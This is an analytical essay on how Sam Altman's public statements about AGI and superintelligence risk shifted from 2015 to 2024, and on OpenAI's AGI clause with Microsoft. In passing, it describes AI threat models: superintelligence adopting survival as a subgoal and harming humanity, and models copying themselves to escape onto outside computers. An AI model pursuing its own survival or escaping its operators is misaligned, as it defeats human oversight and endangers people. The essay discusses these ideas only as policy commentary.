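# Sam Altman's changing account of how much AGI will change the world

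## What Altman warned of between 2015 and 2023

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and in 2015 he and a group of early backers, including Elon Musk, launched OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. Altman has long held that advanced AI could end humanity and that OpenAI should build it. In 2024 he added that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change the world less than people expect, which some observers took as a reversal. How much of a reversal it was depends on what he had said earlier and which kind of machine he was describing.

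OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI by its economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and in May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described it as well beyond even AGI in capability. A system could meet the Charter's definition by doing most paid jobs somewhat better than the people who hold them, without having any means of overpowering a civilisation. Someone can therefore consistently believe that AGI will arrive rather quietly and that superintelligence might kill everyone. However, Altman has not always kept to the Charter's wording, and has quite often just said "AI".

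### The 2015 posts and the "great companies" remark

Altman set out his fears in two posts on his blog while he ran Y Combinator and before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his name for superintelligence, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He avoided the word "artificial" because it seemed to imply something unreal or not very good.

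Altman ranked superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) as the greatest threat mainly because of the size of the possible loss. He thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. But a virus would probably leave survivors somewhere, and SMI might not. People also already feared most of the other big threats.

Altman argued that SMI could wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some other goal and caring nothing about them either way. He compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without any ill will towards bacteria. Most goals, he wrote, could make use of resources that people are using. Most AI programs try to optimise a "fitness function", a score that someone has chosen for them, and sooner or later someone will probably choose "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody does, a capable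 system may adopt survival as a subgoal, because staying in existence helps with many other goals. He added that programs often reach their targets in unpredicted ways, which he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. He also wrote that it might not be possible for humanity to survive SMI.

He was much less sure about timing. He described progress as a "double exponential", a curve whose exponent grows exponentially. For t = 2, 3 and 4, an ordinary exponential such as 2^t gives 4, 8 and 16, while the double exponential 2^(2^t) gives 16, 256 and 65,536. Altman's reason was that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially and that self-improving software would do so too. Multiplying two exponential trends gives only a steeper exponential, so the extra acceleration has to come from recursive self-improvement, in which each system increases the speed at which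 the next one gets better. Altman mostly asserted that this would happen, without showing why. If it did, development "may look relatively slow and then all of a sudden go vertical". He added in the same sentence that the change might instead be so gradual that people would barely perceive it.

Altman would not say whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred. He thought human intelligence might emerge from a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power. If so, researchers could be one algorithm away, or they could be completely off track. He conceded that 40 years of work had brought little progress on learning and creativity. But he also thought people overlooked progress because, each time a program mastered something like chess, they decided the problem had never been that hard.

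The sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, was about regulation. Altman wanted the US government, and every other government, to regulate SMI development, and he thought the US would need a new agency because it had lost the trust of the technology industry. He proposed that:

1. Regulators look for groups that are building SMI or already getting significant help from machine intelligence, and that companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to reveal how.
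2. Developers beyond a certain checkpoint work on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let third parties review parts of the code.
3. The first SMI operate under rules: do no direct or indirect harm to humanity, detect other SMI projects without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Governments pay for research by groups that comply, especially research on safety.
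5. Governments work out a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI, perhaps through some merger of humans and machines.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such operating rules into a machine, and he doubted that sealed computers and code reviews would stop anything except accidental errors. He expected the first serious dangers to come from people and SMI working together, for instance to wreck financial markets or air traffic control. He thought SMI itself was "probably still decades away".

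In the second post, Altman wrote that SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that in his opinion this was "not the default case". He meant that a good outcome would take deliberate work and that without it, things would probably go some other way. This loosely worded expectation goes further than his later warnings.

Altman's most quoted remark from that year is looser. In June 2015 he spoke on stage at an Airbnb conference, prompted by Mike Curtis, the company's vice-president of engineering. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm …*, listed his answer on the AI market among his "most choice thoughts": AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but in the meantime there would be great companies. Eight years later Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed about what he unleashed*,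 judged the line "at least partially in jest", which seems right given the setting and the punchline. But in the same conversation Altman said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such work. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, treated the concern as sincere and noted that the sum was four orders of magnitude larger than the grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The joke exaggerates what Altman had written a few months earlier, but not by much. He said only "AI", so the remark can't be read as specifically about AGI or superintelligence.

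### "Lights out for all of us"

By January 2023 Altman was running OpenAI, the most talked-about company in AI. ChatGPT was about six weeks old when Connie Loizos interviewed him for StrictlyVC at a venture capital event in San Francisco on 12 January. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT …* (Bove, 2023) put OpenAI's reported valuation that month at just under $29 billion.

Altman's famous phrase "lights out for all of us" came from his answer to an audience member who asked for his best and worst cases for AI. His best case included systems that discover more in a year than humanity has in seventy thousand, probes sent across the universe, abundance, and help in resolving deadlocks. He said the good case was so good that anyone describing it sounds crazy. "Lights out" was his worst case, and he attached no probability to it. He did not specify AGI or superintelligence here either, though the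 mention of interstellar probes suggests he had superintelligence in mind.

He then said that in the short term he worried more about "accidental misuse" of a very powerful system than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He added that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal a lot about themselves when they describe what AGI will be like. This was a little unfair to them and to his earlier self, since in 2015 he had explained how a system with no ill will could still be lethal. His emphasis had moved from machines pursuing their own goals towards people mishandling powerful tools.

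He had also changed his mind about safety research. In 2015 he had called the work needed to make SMI safe almost entirely separate from the work of getting machine intelligence to function. Now he called capabilities and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) "almost the same thing", because progress on one had helped the other. He had some basis for this, since people found ChatGPT useful partly because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. But safety matters most once systems are strong enough to kill people, and making systems stronger sooner does not obviously make them safer at that point. In the same answer, Altman also said that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety work and that he wanted much more of it.

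Asked how far away AGI was, Altman declined to give a date. He said the transition would be "much blurrier" and more gradual than people think, and that people would disagree about when to declare that AGI had arrived. He hoped it would start early and proceed slowly. He gave the same reason for releasing something as weak and imperfect as ChatGPT. Because OpenAI expected a large economic impact, he thought people and institutions should begin adjusting while the stakes were fairly low. He said Covid had shown that society can adapt to massive changes faster than he would have thought. He was already lowering expectations for GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, saying that people who hoped it would be an actual AGI were "begging to be disappointed".

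### From the February plan to the extinction statement

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, Altman argued at length for a gradual transition to AGI, which he defined as systems "generally smarter than humans", a looser standard than the Charter's. He expected powerful AI to greatly speed up progress in the world, so he wanted people to encounter it in steps. He wrote that some in the field considered the risks fictitious, and that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right but would operate as if the risks were existential.

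The post also separates AGI from what follows it more clearly than anything he had written before. The first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and progress would probably continue past it, perhaps for a long time at the pace of the previous decade. If so, the world could become extremely different and the risks could be extraordinary. He gave two worst cases for this later stage, a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. He linked AGI itself to misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, along with a "turbocharged" global economy. He also allowed that the gap between the two stages could be short. An AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and even a transition that started slowly would probably go fast at the end.

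On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that he may have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. The 2015 post does not mention employment, but Altman did not correct Blumenthal and answered about jobs. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it did tasks rather than whole jobs, and that it would automate some jobs away entirely but far better ones would follow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then said that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that he had never told the senators what it was. After that, Altman said, without mentioning extinction, that he feared the industry would "cause significant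 harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong".

He asked Congress for measures close to his 2015 list. He wanted a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. When pressed for thresholds, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for the period "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", which might take a long time, and not for the models of the day. He was therefore asking for strict precautions against AGI and not only against superintelligence. He opposed a six-month pause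 in training, though he expected that developers would at some point find something they did not understand and need to stop.

The written version is milder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) forecast "significant economic impacts from AI in the near-term", with a mix of higher productivity and new, changed and lost jobs. That sentence is about AI in general and does not mention AGI.

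Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a far starker warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence, its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, names Altman among the leaders of the major AI laboratories who signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. The statement doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence by name, and it gives no probability of extinction. Someone who put that probability at one in a hundred could sign it, so the signature is evidence that Altman took the worst case seriously, but not that he expected it.

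Altman also had more immediate worries that year. Shin collected several, including new pathogens, cyberattacks, and his fear that launching ChatGPT might already have been a terrible mistake. Another comes from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Altman worried about disinformation or economic shocks "at a level far beyond anything we're prepared for" and added that this "doesn't require superintelligence".

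### What he had forecast by the end of 2023

Altman's tone had softened well before 2024. In 2015 he thought a good outcome from superintelligence was not the default, but by 2023 he presented catastrophe as the bad end of a wide range of outcomes, serious enough to plan for. He did not give a probability of extinction or a date for AGI in any of these statements. He came closest to a date in May 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

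Altman expected AGI to bring large changes, including much faster progress in the world, a heavy economic impact and the loss of some occupations. But he also had not predicted that its arrival would itself be the disaster. He had not said how different ordinary life would feel in the first years after someone built an AGI, except that the transition would be blurry and that he hoped it would be slow.

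## What he said at Davos and at the DealBook Summit in 2024

In January 2024, Altman began to say more about those first years while in Davos, Switzerland, for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. OpenAI's board had fired him two months earlier, but he had returned as chief executive within days. He spoke at several events that week and made AGI sound much more alarming at some than at others.

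### Davos

Altman told Brad Stone of Bloomberg that AGI might arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future". He predicted that it would change the world and people's jobs "much less than we all think". CNBC Africa, in *Tech execs say a type of AI that can outdo humans*, took him to mean that fears of dramatic disruption are overblown. But his prediction is vague because he didn't say how much change he thought people expected. If they expect extinction or universal abundance, AGI could change the world much less than that and still matter more than the internet.

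Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, described more of the interview in *AI 48 Exponentials in Geometry* (2024). By his account, Altman admitted that the claim would once have made no sense to him either. Altman reasoned that human drives are very strong, and that AGI would do parts of jobs while people adjusted. About half an hour in, he added that the world would change more slowly than people imagine and then more quickly. VentureBeat (2024) quoted the "much less" line without that addition.

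On 17 January Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, spoke with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. Altman said that when AGI comes, "the world will freak out for two weeks" and then people will go back to human things. He called AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a new model each year that is a lot better than the last. He also said that nobody agrees any more on what AGI means. This fits poorly with his prediction of a two-week reaction, since people would have to recognise AGI to react to its arrival.

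The same day, he told Ina Fried of Axios that AI would "help vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery". He didn't expect this to happen in 2024, but said that "when it happens it's a big, big deal", as Morrone reported in *Axios AI+* (2024). He could hold both views if he thought the acceleration would come some time after AGI, or that discoveries would take years to reach ordinary people.

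He sounded more worried on 18 January, on a Forum panel moderated by the CNN journalist Fareed Zakaria. Hetzner (2024) reports in *ChatGPT's creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better* that Altman predicted stress would rise as researchers got closer to AGI, and that he gave the week of his firing as an early example. He said that with each step towards very powerful AI, "everybody's character gets like +10 crazy points". He thought the stress was appropriate given the "very high stakes". When Zakaria asked what people would still be best at, Altman conceded that "it does feel different this time".

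He justified his calm on that panel partly by pointing to chess. According to the World Economic Forum's account, *Davos 2024* (2024), he recalled that commentators expected the game to die after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He said chess is now more popular than ever, and almost nobody watches two computers play each other. He expected people to stay interested in people, and jobs to shift towards choosing and curating. But spectators watch chess for the players, while a company rarely cares who processes its invoices, so chess is a weak guide to most work.

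Altman was still worried about the technical problem of alignment in the week when he was playing down the effects of AGI. He told the panel that current alignment techniques would not scale to much more powerful systems and that "we're going to need to invent new things".

### Stanford and 20VC

Altman repeated the slower-then-faster forecast in a talk at Stanford University that spring, where Ravi Belani, an adjunct lecturer, interviewed him for Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). Belani asked whether he feared a cataclysm or something more insidious, like TikTok's effect on people's attention. In a clip from Stanford eCorner, *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), Altman said he worried more about the subtle dangers because people are more likely to overlook them. He called the cataclysmic dangers "really serious", but said people at least know to look out for them.

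He then said that, as with other major technologies, things would change less than people think in the short term and more than they think in the long term. He worried about whether society would have enough time to work out a new social contract.

In another 2024 interview, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he said that the road to AGI "should be a giant power struggle" and that he expected one. People don't usually fight that hard over something minor, although they might fight over AGI because of what it leads to.

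In November, in an interview with Harry Stebbings for the venture capital podcast 20VC, Altman imagined people in five years saying "man, the AGI moment came and went", while the pace of progress in AI and the rest of science was "totally crazy". Yet he expected "surprisingly little" change in society, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. He compared this to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He said that five years earlier people would have denied that computers were about to pass the test, but computers then passed it and the milestone went whooshing by.

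### The DealBook interview

Altman made his fullest statement on 4 December 2024, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the New York Times DealBook Summit. The newspaper's notes to the recording, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), describe AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, but Altman seems to have had something more modest in mind.

Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less", as Heath quotes him in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, an article for The Verge. He also said that many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". After someone builds AGI, he said, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way" and "things grow faster". He described a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

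Altman thought the economic upheaval would come somewhat later than most people expect, because of "a lot of inertia in society". He thought "maybe not that much changes" for the first couple of years, and maybe a lot would change after that.

So Altman was predicting a delay of about two years, though he qualified both halves of the prediction with "maybe" and expected faster growth even during the delay. McKay (2024), in *OpenAI's Altman*, also reports that he acknowledged possible upheaval in the economy and the job market. Altman defended OpenAI's practice of releasing products early, saying "we need to start while the stakes are lower", which was also his argument for releasing ChatGPT.

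### Does a quiet arrival follow?

Altman never set this out as a formal argument, but his remarks over the year amount to one:

1. AI improves continuously, so AGI will be another step along a curve and not a sudden break.
2. People and institutions take up new technology slowly, so even a very capable system changes little at first.
3. The gravest dangers come from superintelligence, which lies a long way beyond AGI.

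It is meant to follow that the arrival of AGI will matter less than people expect.

Continuous progress is much weaker evidence that AGI will have a modest impact than Altman suggests. If some measure of AI capability doubled every year, no single year would look like a break, but the measure would grow 1,024-fold in ten years. The double exponential that Altman described in 2015 is also a smooth curve.

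Smooth progress can also have abrupt effects when a task has a threshold. Suppose an AI agent does a 100-step job in which any mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes the job about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% accuracy per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. After an improvement of less than one percentage point per step, an employer who had ignored the system may start relying on it.

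Continuity does support the claim that no particular day will stand out. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and that people would probably disagree about even the year. If he is right, the "AGI moment" matters little mainly because there isn't one, and the decade around AGI's arrival could still be extraordinary.

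Slow adoption is a better reason to expect a quiet start. In the same Axios newsletter, Neil Irwin reported from Davos that companies usually don't change their processes quickly. They have to vet software for security and accuracy and retrain their staff, and productivity growth may slow while they do it. But these delays affect some actors far more than others. An AI company can use its own systems for AI research almost at once, and a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need to retrain a workforce.

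Altman's own evidence on how fast society adapts is also mixed. In 2023 he had cited Covid as a sign that it can adapt quickly. People adapt faster in emergencies, and they might also do so if they fear losing to a competitor with cheaper AI. If society does adapt slowly, it will be less prepared for whatever comes next, which was his worry at Stanford.

The Turing test comparison doesn't help him much. Passing the test shows that a machine can hold a conversation, which doesn't require anyone to change how they work. But employers would have a strong financial reason to use a machine that met the Charter's definition of AGI. Altman's remark to Bloomberg about AGI doing "parts" of jobs fits a weaker system than the one the Charter defines.

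Some dangers plausibly require superintelligence, above all a machine overpowering humanity by itself, but others don't. A system could cross either threshold Altman had suggested to the Senate, on manipulation or on biological agents, without being an AGI. In an October 2023 post noted by VentureBeat, he predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. At DealBook he said only that "a lot of" the concerns come later, which doesn't rule out these earlier dangers.

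The "long continuation" may not be very long either. Heath notes that Altman had recently suggested that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025 and superintelligence "in a few thousand days". Two to three thousand days is about five and a half to eight years, which would put superintelligence between 2030 and early 2033. On these figures, governments might have five to eight years between the two. They might have less if AGI speeds up AI research, a possibility Altman himself had raised in February 2023.

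It is therefore plausible that most workplaces would change little in the first year or two after AGI. The argument that AGI would be fairly safe is weaker, because it depends on a gap that nobody knows how to measure.

### Old statements beside new ones

Some of Altman's apparent reversals come from comparing statements about different kinds of AI. VentureBeat contrasted his Davos remarks with his 2023 warning of "grievous harm", under a heading that attributed the harm to AGI. His warning was about "a misaligned superintelligent AGI". Altman invited the confusion by combining superintelligence and AGI in one phrase, but he was not predicting that the first AGI would cause such harm.

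| Question | Before 2024 | In 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI end humanity? | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat (2015) | Many safety concerns arise after AGI (DealBook) | The subject: AGI in place of superintelligence |
| Is AGI itself dangerous? | It brings misuse and drastic accidents, and the US should license developers on the way to it (2023) | "The world mostly goes on" (DealBook) | A real conflict, though a partial one |
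| What happens to the economy? | AGI could turbocharge it (2023) | Growth speeds up, with little disruption for a couple of years and then perhaps a lot (DealBook) | Mostly emphasis, plus a new forecast of delay |
| What happens to jobs? | AI will automate some away entirely, and better ones will follow (2023) | Jobs change "much less than we all think" (Davos) | Emphasis |
| How far is AGI from superintelligence? | Perhaps a long way, perhaps a short one (2023) | A "long continuation" (DealBook) | He stressed the slower of two possibilities |

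The most serious conflict is over whether AGI itself is dangerous. If AGI can arrive while the world carries on much as before, it is harder to see why companies approaching it should need a government licence. Altman could reasonably answer that regulators have to be in place before superintelligence and that AGI is the last convenient point to start. But he gave the senators a somewhat different argument, telling them about near-term dangers such as new pathogens.

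### How people reacted

After Davos, VentureBeat called Altman's tone "noticeably softened" and "far less prophetic". Futurism's *Close-Ish Future News* contrasted him with other attendees who expected dramatic job losses that year, and remarked that his claim came easily to someone with his wealth. Ivison's *Different views Altman's optimism vs IMF's caution* contrasted him with the International Monetary Fund, which had warned that AI could adversely affect 40% of jobs worldwide. The Fund was talking about AI in general, so it was predicting a larger upheaval than Altman was from a technology that might fall well short of AGI.

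The DealBook interview drew harsher criticism. The Verge's *AGI is coming and nobody cares* (2024), a podcast episode introduction, describes Altman's "about-face" and a "goalpost-moving" industry. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* calls his change of position a "flip-flop" and cites his Senate warning that the technology could go "quite wrong". That warning was about AI in general, so it doesn't by itself prove that he changed his position on AGI.

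Heath argued that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. He had a point, because the arrival of a machine that outperforms people at most paid work sounds like a bigger event than the one Altman described to Sorkin. But Altman had already distinguished AGI from superintelligence in 2023.

Soon afterwards, Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman, made a broader complaint about definitions in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, which doesn't discuss the DealBook interview. He defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's. He thinks OpenAI was close to this definition in February 2023, when it wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans", and that there has been "mission creep" ever since. One of his examples is the Charter's economic definition,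 which he says a company could in principle meet by replacing jobs one at a time with separate narrow systems. That is a good objection to the definition, but the Charter dates from 2018, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI retreated from what it wrote in 2023.

Around the time of the summit, Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, wrote that in his opinion OpenAI had already achieved AGI, and that its reasoning model o1 made this even clearer. He set a low bar, using AGI to mean something "better than most humans at most tasks". If Kazemi was right, Altman's forecast had already come true, since AGI had arrived and most people hadn't noticed. Mowshowitz rejected the claim in *AI #94* (2024), saying that the AGI worth caring about was the kind that would be transformational in a way earlier AI was not, "whatever you choose to call that".

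Mowshowitz had also written the closest reading of the Davos remarks. He thought Altman's view, taken at face value, was "an incredibly scary belief for Altman to have", and that a world with real AGI that changed so little was incoherent. He objected that Altman kept presenting AI as a tool without warning that it might stop being one, and made the same complaint about the Forum panel in *AI 48 The Talk of Davos*. But he gave Altman credit for saying things he seemed to actually believe.

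The remark about slower and then quicker change led Mowshowitz to a more charitable interpretation, quite close to his own view. In this interpretation, AI changes surprisingly little in the first phase and things mostly go well, but once systems pass certain thresholds, everything changes very fast and "might kill everyone". The main difference, he thought, was that Altman's first phase included systems that Altman called AGI. But after a later interview, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that Altman's model of AGI's impact was "super weird if you take it seriously".

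## Why the message changed: the Microsoft contract and other explanations

While Altman was telling audiences that AGI would arrive quietly, OpenAI had a large financial stake in what counted as AGI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company, and its contract gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI. Altman might have made AGI sound modest and close because he was preparing to declare it. But he may also have been managing expectations or using "AGI" to mean something weaker than before, or he may simply have changed his mind.

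### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording of each version of the deal. In the first version, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

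The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and names Microsoft as a co-defendant. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement takes its definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI stated on its website that AGI fell outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, in a passage Musk's lawyers quoted in a complaint reproduced by HackerNoon. Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI".

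Under the 2019 terms, a declaration of AGI would have left Microsoft with the older technology and no claim on AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting on the courtroom testimony of Microsoft's Satya Nadella in May 2026, also said that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

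The 2023 agreement reportedly added a test based on profit. In December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to the summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Evidence from the trial makes that figure plausible. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, and Nadella confirmed the numbers on the stand, as GeekWire reported. Microsoft's return would account for most of the $100 billion. According to a footnote in the memo, that return would grow by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. If the test was tied to what investors were owed, the amount needed to pass it was rising every year.

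It is less clear how the profit test and the board's decision fitted together. "Only when" suggests that the board could not declare AGI until OpenAI had a system capable of generating the required profits. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes two separate triggers. The board had sole authority to declare AGI, and Microsoft risked losing later models either after a declaration or once the technology reached a set level of profitability. Microsoft would have kept the existing models in both cases. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents likewise treats a board declaration as enough to cut Microsoft off from future models.

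The reporting also conflicts on whether an AGI decision could affect Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology before 2030. The Decoder relayed a claim by one of The Information's sources that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the clause gave OpenAI little leverage in 2024. But The Information later described a board decision on AGI as the one risk to Microsoft's access through 2030. Nadella's testimony fits the later description better, at least for the early agreements.

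The two companies announced the next version of the agreement themselves on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. Verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. If it came before 2030, it would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from AGI, but its own declaration was no longer enough to secure that gain.

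The clause lasted six more months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft announced an amendment under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the clause no longer applied, and GeekWire reported during the trial that the companies had removed it.

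### Was Altman preparing to declare AGI?

The suspicion about the contract has four premises:

1. OpenAI wanted better terms from Microsoft.
2. A credible threat to declare AGI would help it get them.
3. The threat becomes more credible if people expect AGI to be near and fairly modest.
4. Altman played AGI down for this reason.

The first premise is well supported. In October 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed 19 people familiar with the relationship, reported that OpenAI had spent the past year trying to renegotiate for more computing power and lower costs. Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?*, which carries extracts, says OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion that year. Its internal documents showed annual computing costs rising from at least $5.4 billion in 2024 to $37.5 billion in 2029.

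The second premise rests mostly on unnamed sources, but later events support it. According to the same New York Times report, the clause was meant to stop a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI, but by then OpenAI's executives saw it "as a path to a better contract" (quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*). *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) says that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely because of one impressive model.

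The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft withheld its approval of OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 because it wanted the clause removed. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said in a deposition that the company's approval rights covered the restructuring, and according to GeekWire's review, a large SoftBank-led investment depended on the restructuring closing by the end of the year. Microsoft probably would not have used that bargaining power to remove a clause it thought worthless.

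The third premise is much weaker, because Altman couldn't change the contract's definition of AGI in an interview. His remarks might even have helped Microsoft if the dispute had gone to court, since a system that leaves the world mostly as it was doesn't sound like one that meets the Charter's definition.

If the profit test was binding, it weakens the premise further. The Decoder notes that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. The test reportedly concerned the ability to generate $100 billion in profits, so OpenAI might not have needed to earn them first. But it would have had to argue that its technology could make that much while its chief executive was telling people that AGI would matter much less than they thought. At most, the premise is right that a board would find it less embarrassing to declare AGI if people expected less of it.

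The fourth premise is an inference from timing, which fits only one of the two main occasions. Altman spoke at DealBook less than two months after the New York Times report, but he spoke at Davos nine months before it. OpenAI had been renegotiating for about a year by October 2024, so the talks may already have started when he was at Davos, but the report doesn't show that executives saw the clause as leverage that early.

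Relations with Microsoft were also warm just before Davos. Microsoft had helped Altman get his job back in November 2023, and in a text message that became a court exhibit he promised its executives "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". He predicted the two-week freak-out while sharing a stage with Nadella. If he was sending Microsoft a message, it seems at least as likely that he was reassuring it. He had also forecast a blurry, gradual transition in January 2023, the month Microsoft made its $10 billion investment.

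The Decoder's December 2024 article adds that both companies were reportedly considering dropping the clause as part of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. This counts against the idea that Altman was planning to declare AGI, but much less against the idea that he was bargaining, because OpenAI could get more for giving up the clause if Microsoft believed OpenAI might use it.

If the contract made Altman play AGI down, he lost that reason when the clause ended in April 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that that November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. This sequence fits the contract explanation but is weak evidence for it. The proposal was about superintelligence, which Altman had not played down in 2024, and AI had become far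 more capable in the meantime, which could alone explain why he sounded more worried.

So the contract may have given Altman an extra reason to talk as he did at DealBook, but it doesn't explain well why he started talking that way.

### Calming people down

Expectation management means shaping what other people expect, whatever the speaker privately believes. If Altman was doing this, we would expect him to have made AGI's effects sound small to people who might panic, regulate or feel let down by OpenAI's products, and large to potential investors.

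Altman has sometimes tried to lower expectations, including before GPT-4 came out. In January 2025, when rumours of a breakthrough were spreading on X, he posted that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and he asked people to "cut your expectations 100x". But on both occasions he was talking about what OpenAI had built, not how much AGI would matter once it existed. Someone who expected AGI to transform everything could have written the same post. Earlier that month, he had also written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, a claim that would tend to raise expectations.

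In August 2025, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, accused AI companies of playing down AGI to avoid regulation. He campaigns for stricter rules, and he inferred the motive from who benefits. His accusation also came eight months after DealBook, so it is at best indirect evidence about what Altman was doing in 2024.

Playing down AGI's impact would have been convenient for OpenAI in one regulatory matter, its plan to unwind its capped-profit structure. GeekWire's review dates the announcement of that plan to 27 December 2024, about three weeks after DealBook. The plan had to get past the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and Nolan describes how nonprofit groups lobbied them to block it. Giving investors a larger stake in a company is easier to defend if its main invention won't change much at first. But this is only an inference from the dates,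 and Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, when a company that feared regulation would have had reason to stay quiet.

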